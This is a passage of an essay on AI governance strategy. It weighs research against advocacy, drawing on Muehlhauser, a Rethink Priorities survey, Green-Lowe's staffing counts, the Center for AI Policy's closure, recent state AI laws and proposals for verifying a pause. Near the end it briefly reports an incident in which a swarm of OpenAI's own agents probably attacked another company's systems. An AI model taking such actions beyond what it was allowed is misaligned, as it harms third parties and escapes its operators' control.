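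Two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Muehlhauser wrote that "much has changed" and listed a dozen policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. He believed that the United States regulates too much in general and that most people underrate the benefits of fast innovation. But half the experts who had answered a survey on AI saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and he thought this justified ambitious and thoughtful regulation. He said that the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that further analysis could easily change them.

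The experts' fear is a good reason to regulate if regulation would help, but it doesn't help in choosing a rule. Muehlhauser at first found it hard to name goals that would clearly help, but later named twelve that probably would. Under the model in the second section, a person can reasonably campaign at that point if mistakes are easy to reverse or the opportunity may soon close, and should otherwise look for more evidence.

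In October and November 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities approached 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term point of view, and 107 replied to its survey. It asked how they thought humanity could get safely through the development of powerful AI, how high they thought the existential risk was, and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. It published the results in 2023 as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*.

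The sample was small, but the field was small too. A bigger problem is that over half of those invited didn't answer, and everyone invited already took a particular interest in the long-term future, so their agreement would not have shown that outside experts agreed. Asking whether to fund work on a goal also differs from asking whether the goal would help. Someone might want to fund work on licensing because they are unsure whether licences are a good idea. An average can hide this kind of doubt. If 70 respondents favoured a goal and 37 thought it harmful, the average would look mildly favourable despite the objections of about a third of the experts.

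The organisers first shared the full results only with people who asked for access. They later opened them to anyone with the link, partly because their view of the risks and benefits had changed, according to a note with *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Most of the answers predate ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so they describe the field just before the events that changed the minds of Muehlhauser and MIRI's leaders.

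### Three researchers for every advocate

By 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for strict AI safety laws, thought the field had waited long enough. He based his estimate of three researchers per advocate on the public websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, and was confident that the true ratio by his method was between three and four to one.

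He sorted people mainly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He classified managers and support staff by their organisation's work. He left out government employees, technical researchers, field-builders and professors who didn't belong to a policy institute. He did not publish the list, because some of the organisations prefer not to be known for work on catastrophic risk, but he offered to share it with anyone who had a good reason to see it.

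The ratio changes somewhat with the choices he made:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 3.6 |
| Add the 10 staff of his own group as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add 22 staff of Epoch AI, who study AI trends, as researchers | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British institutes | 4.8 |

Many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. The adjusted totals are about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still almost three to one. The imbalance therefore seems real, at least among people who work on catastrophic risk, but it is harder to say whether it is a mistake.

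He thought it was, because he saw advocacy as the central activity and research as support. If two people are building houses, he argued, one of them shouldn't spend the year surveying the land, although a crew of a thousand can easily use a surveyor. To decide how much support a team could afford, he classified work by its distance from the people who can change an AI company's incentives:

| Level | Work | Example |
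|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Giving a legislator a question to ask at a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing a model bill, or polling voters about it |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about which AI systems a bill should cover |
| 4 | Theory | Listing the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe |

He wanted most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent at level 2. He thought many papers at levels 3 and 4 were excellent but very unlikely to influence a decision. Meanwhile, many politicians lacked basic information. In December 2024, he surprised staff in at least five congressional offices by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a legislator's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

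His argument about support staff is sound when research only makes advocates slightly more effective. With 60 advocates, a researcher who makes each of them 1 per cent more effective adds as much as 0.6 of an advocate, so another advocate would be better. With 600 advocates, the same researcher adds as much as six. But a researcher who finds that a measure would do harm stops all 60 advocates from pushing for it. Whether research is only support therefore depends on whether the basic questions have been answered.

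### Green-Lowe's answers to those who would wait

Green-Lowe argued that AI governance had passed the stage at which deep uncertainty is appropriate, which he limited to the start of a field, when its central concepts are still unsettled. He thought the obstacle was now developers' incentives rather than ignorance. Executives, he argued, capture a larger share of the benefits of releasing a model early than they bear of the harm. He proposed making developers check with someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher legally protected from dismissal, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

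He estimated that a strict regime would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. A 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, at a conservative $1 million a life, would be worth $1 trillion, far more than the regime would cost. If a rule might instead raise the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is still $800 billion at 90 per cent confidence that it helps, and $20 billion at 51 per cent. At 49 per cent, the rule does $20 billion of expected harm. His calculation is therefore a strong answer to objections about expense, but not to doubts that the rule would reduce the risk at all.

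He answered several versions of that doubt:

- Developers might move abroad. He thought they were unlikely to leave the expensive American cities where their staff want to live, and pointed out that even Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called such threats theatre.
- A law might become outdated. His group's model bill would create an office to revise the technical thresholds, and he thought a law that protected people for a few years was better than none.
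- Rules might protect large companies from competition. He replied that a company with a billion dollars to train a model can pay a million for an audit.
- Politicians might respond by nationalising AI. He found no American precedent for permanently taking over such a large private industry.

A reader replied to the first point that a law could have this effect even if no company left, because investors may put the next data centre in another country. Green-Lowe accepted that this could be inconvenient for American strategy, but thought the reduction in risk was worth the inconvenience. Whether that is right depends on how large the shift would be, which is a question for research.

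He gave separate answers to people who thought the rules were good but the campaign premature. He argued that advocates learn politics by practising it, so more policy papers would not prepare them. If experienced lobbyists were scarce, donors could pay recruiters and offer multi-year contracts. He thought delay would not prevent opposition either, because the industry would notice any serious bill. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them.

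A commenter objected to this last comparison. Outside lobbyists often serve many clients, and in 2024 some lobbyists from the same firm represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group. Companies also lobby on copyright, privacy and competition, so only some of the 299 were working on advanced AI. Green-Lowe replied that he meant to count the people likely to notice a bill, and that total spending would be a better measure of influence. But spending is also spread across issues. If a company spends $10 million on lobbying and a tenth of it concerns AI safety, the relevant sum is $1 million, and even that doesn't measure how much the next advocate would achieve.

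His last argument was that regulation takes a long time. He estimated that even a bill with overwhelming support in May 2025 might not lead to working regulations until October 2027, because Congress and then the responsible agency would each need many months. Without such support, a new movement might need three years to build it, delaying the effect until about 2030. These delays are a good reason to start building support early, but they don't make an untested demand safer.

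### Backfire, partisanship and weak evidence

Some AI safety funders considered advocacy riskier than research, since a careless campaign can turn one party against the subject or help pass a bad law, while a disappointing paper mostly wastes money. Green-Lowe believed that competent advocates rarely do net harm. He estimated that people from strongly left-wing places needed about four hours of training to stop using arguments that mark them as partisans, and he advised advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties.

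A commenter replied that the damage had already happened in another way. Advocates had taken technical proposals to President Biden's administration, which adopted some of them, and this alone had made Republicans oppose an issue that had been fairly neutral. Another commenter thought Republican opposition was weak and might not last. Green-Lowe agreed that an order issued by one party's president was a mistake, particularly one he thought would reduce the risk only slightly. Someone else defended the order, arguing that companies that must report safety test results have a reason to improve them.

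This problem came from the choice of route, so training in tone could not have prevented it. Green-Lowe's own remedy, finding sponsors from both parties, suits the problem better but makes the work slower. Advocates who think they have only a few years will be tempted to work with whichever party can act at once, and the next government may then reverse what they achieve, as President Trump did when he repealed Biden's order.

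A flawed law can also last a long time. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that Congress has historically passed fewer than one full repeal per two-year session. The employee suggested that critics ask for an expiry date or a renewal requirement instead of opposing the law altogether. But this would give the industry a fixed date on which to attack the law.

Neither side has much evidence about whether advocacy works. Green-Lowe argued that a donor who increases a campaign's resources by 30 per cent must raise its chance of success. That is plausible, but the chance might rise from 10 per cent to 13 per cent or only to 10.1 per cent. The former employee had looked at studies of citizens who contact their legislators and found some signs of an effect, but the evidence was poorly developed. The employee had not reviewed the research on direct lobbying, and concluded that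 nobody should be very confident either way.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025, after about two years, because it ran out of money. It had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week, and eight briefings that reached more than 150 people. Three offices accepted changes to draft bills. The group's main proposal was a licensing system in which independent auditors would test advanced AI. It also drafted smaller bills on cybersecurity, whistleblowers and planning for dangerous models.

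The former employee wrote that they didn't really know whether the work had made a difference. The work was meant to build relationships that would matter later, when an accident or a change in politics made legislators want a bill. If no such moment came within two years, the group would look ineffective however well it had prepared, and donors couldn't distinguish it from a group that would have failed even if one had come.

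One of three competing explanations for the lack of money is that the group wasn't effective enough. It hired quickly, some employees didn't suit their jobs, and two founding members left early after disagreements over direction. The former employee at first blamed funders more, but gave these mistakes greater weight after talking to people who knew how funders saw the group.

Funders may also have demanded too much of advocacy groups in general. They worried, among other things, that a weak group would use up time that legislators could have given to a better one. The former employee thought that an interested legislator usually becomes more willing to meet other groups. Either could be true, depending on how well the first meeting goes.

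The last explanation is that the system favours research regardless of any particular group's merits. Major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy, by the former employee's estimate. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, and none led directly into advocacy. Tax law also prevents donors from deducting gifts to groups whose main work is political advocacy, and many foundations can't give to them at all. The employee's best guess was that about 2.5 per cent of spending on AI safety, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent.

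One group's closure isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Some of the same funders gave money to other advocacy groups, which suggests that they don't refuse to fund advocacy in general and that the group's own mistakes mattered more. But the same pattern could appear if funders set the bar too high, because a few excellent groups would still pass while several useful ones failed. Comparing rejected research and advocacy proposals of similar quality would help, but funders rarely publish what they turn down.

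The employee drew a more modest conclusion than Green-Lowe, who wanted donors to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group. The employee suggested one new group to speak openly about catastrophic risk and another to train advocates. Training advocates is more movement-building than advocacy, and it would still be useful if research later changed what advocates demand.

### What governments have adopted

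When Green-Lowe wrote in 2025, almost no American law placed specific requirements on AI developers. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

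These laws suggest that advocates can turn some demands into rules within a couple of years, and that a failed bill need not prevent a later one. They don't show that the rules reduce the risk of extinction. Still, transparency is a useful early demand because it is unlikely to do much harm and gives researchers and officials information for judging stronger measures. The next useful step is probably to check whether companies comply with these rules and whether anyone acts on the reports.

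Outside audits are at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). A company can invite evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Policy researchers therefore still need to work out what evaluators may see, whom they may tell and who can act on what they find.

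Lawmakers must also decide which systems a rule covers. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. But developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, so training computation is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A study of this problem appeared on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog in August 2026. A law can therefore be in force while researchers are still working out where it should apply.

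### How to pace AI development

Much less is settled about slowing AI across countries. If two governments agree to pause, each needs to know that the other has stopped. Nuclear test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem with underground explosions. One approach for AI is to check how others use large collections of computer chips. In September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team was still publishing answers to basic questions about this kind of verification, such as what it is and what it is for.

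Advocates can point to some political interest, such as the statements from the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures collected in a memo that MIRI's staff updated in October 2026. The memo uses them to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. These statements make an agreement worth preparing, but they leave open which inspections China would accept and whether the American government would accept the same ones.

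A halt would also need a way to end. Bourgon acknowledged in the announcement that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. If they require proof that nobody can provide, the halt becomes permanent, and MIRI's leaders would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built such AI. If they accept weak evidence, the halt may achieve little. A draft treaty therefore provides a text that governments could consider, which is one of the signs of maturity described in the previous section, but enforcement and the conditions for resuming remain open.

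Public pressure grew in 2026 before researchers had settled these points. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably attacked another company's systems in July. By early November, MIRI was describing a global conversation prompted by several such incidents, a resignation from Anthropic, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. This looks like a policy window opening, in Kingdon's sense. The MIRI Technical Governance Team had asked in August whether society would respond to such warning shots, which matters for any plan that relies on them.

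In July 2026, employees of AI companies had made a more limited request in their letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for research and tools that could help pace AI development. A movement can use its influence this way while the main question is open. Governments will be closer to being able to use verification if researchers find that it works. If they find that it doesn't, the signatories can ask for something else without having a failed law to defend.

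The request also has risks. Companies might cite the research as a reason to carry on in the meantime, and a government could use tools for monitoring chips to watch its rivals or its citizens. Supporters can guard against the first risk by setting a target date for the tools and saying what they would want governments to do with them. The second is harder to avoid, because an inspection system strong enough to detect a secret AI project will probably reveal other government and company secrets.
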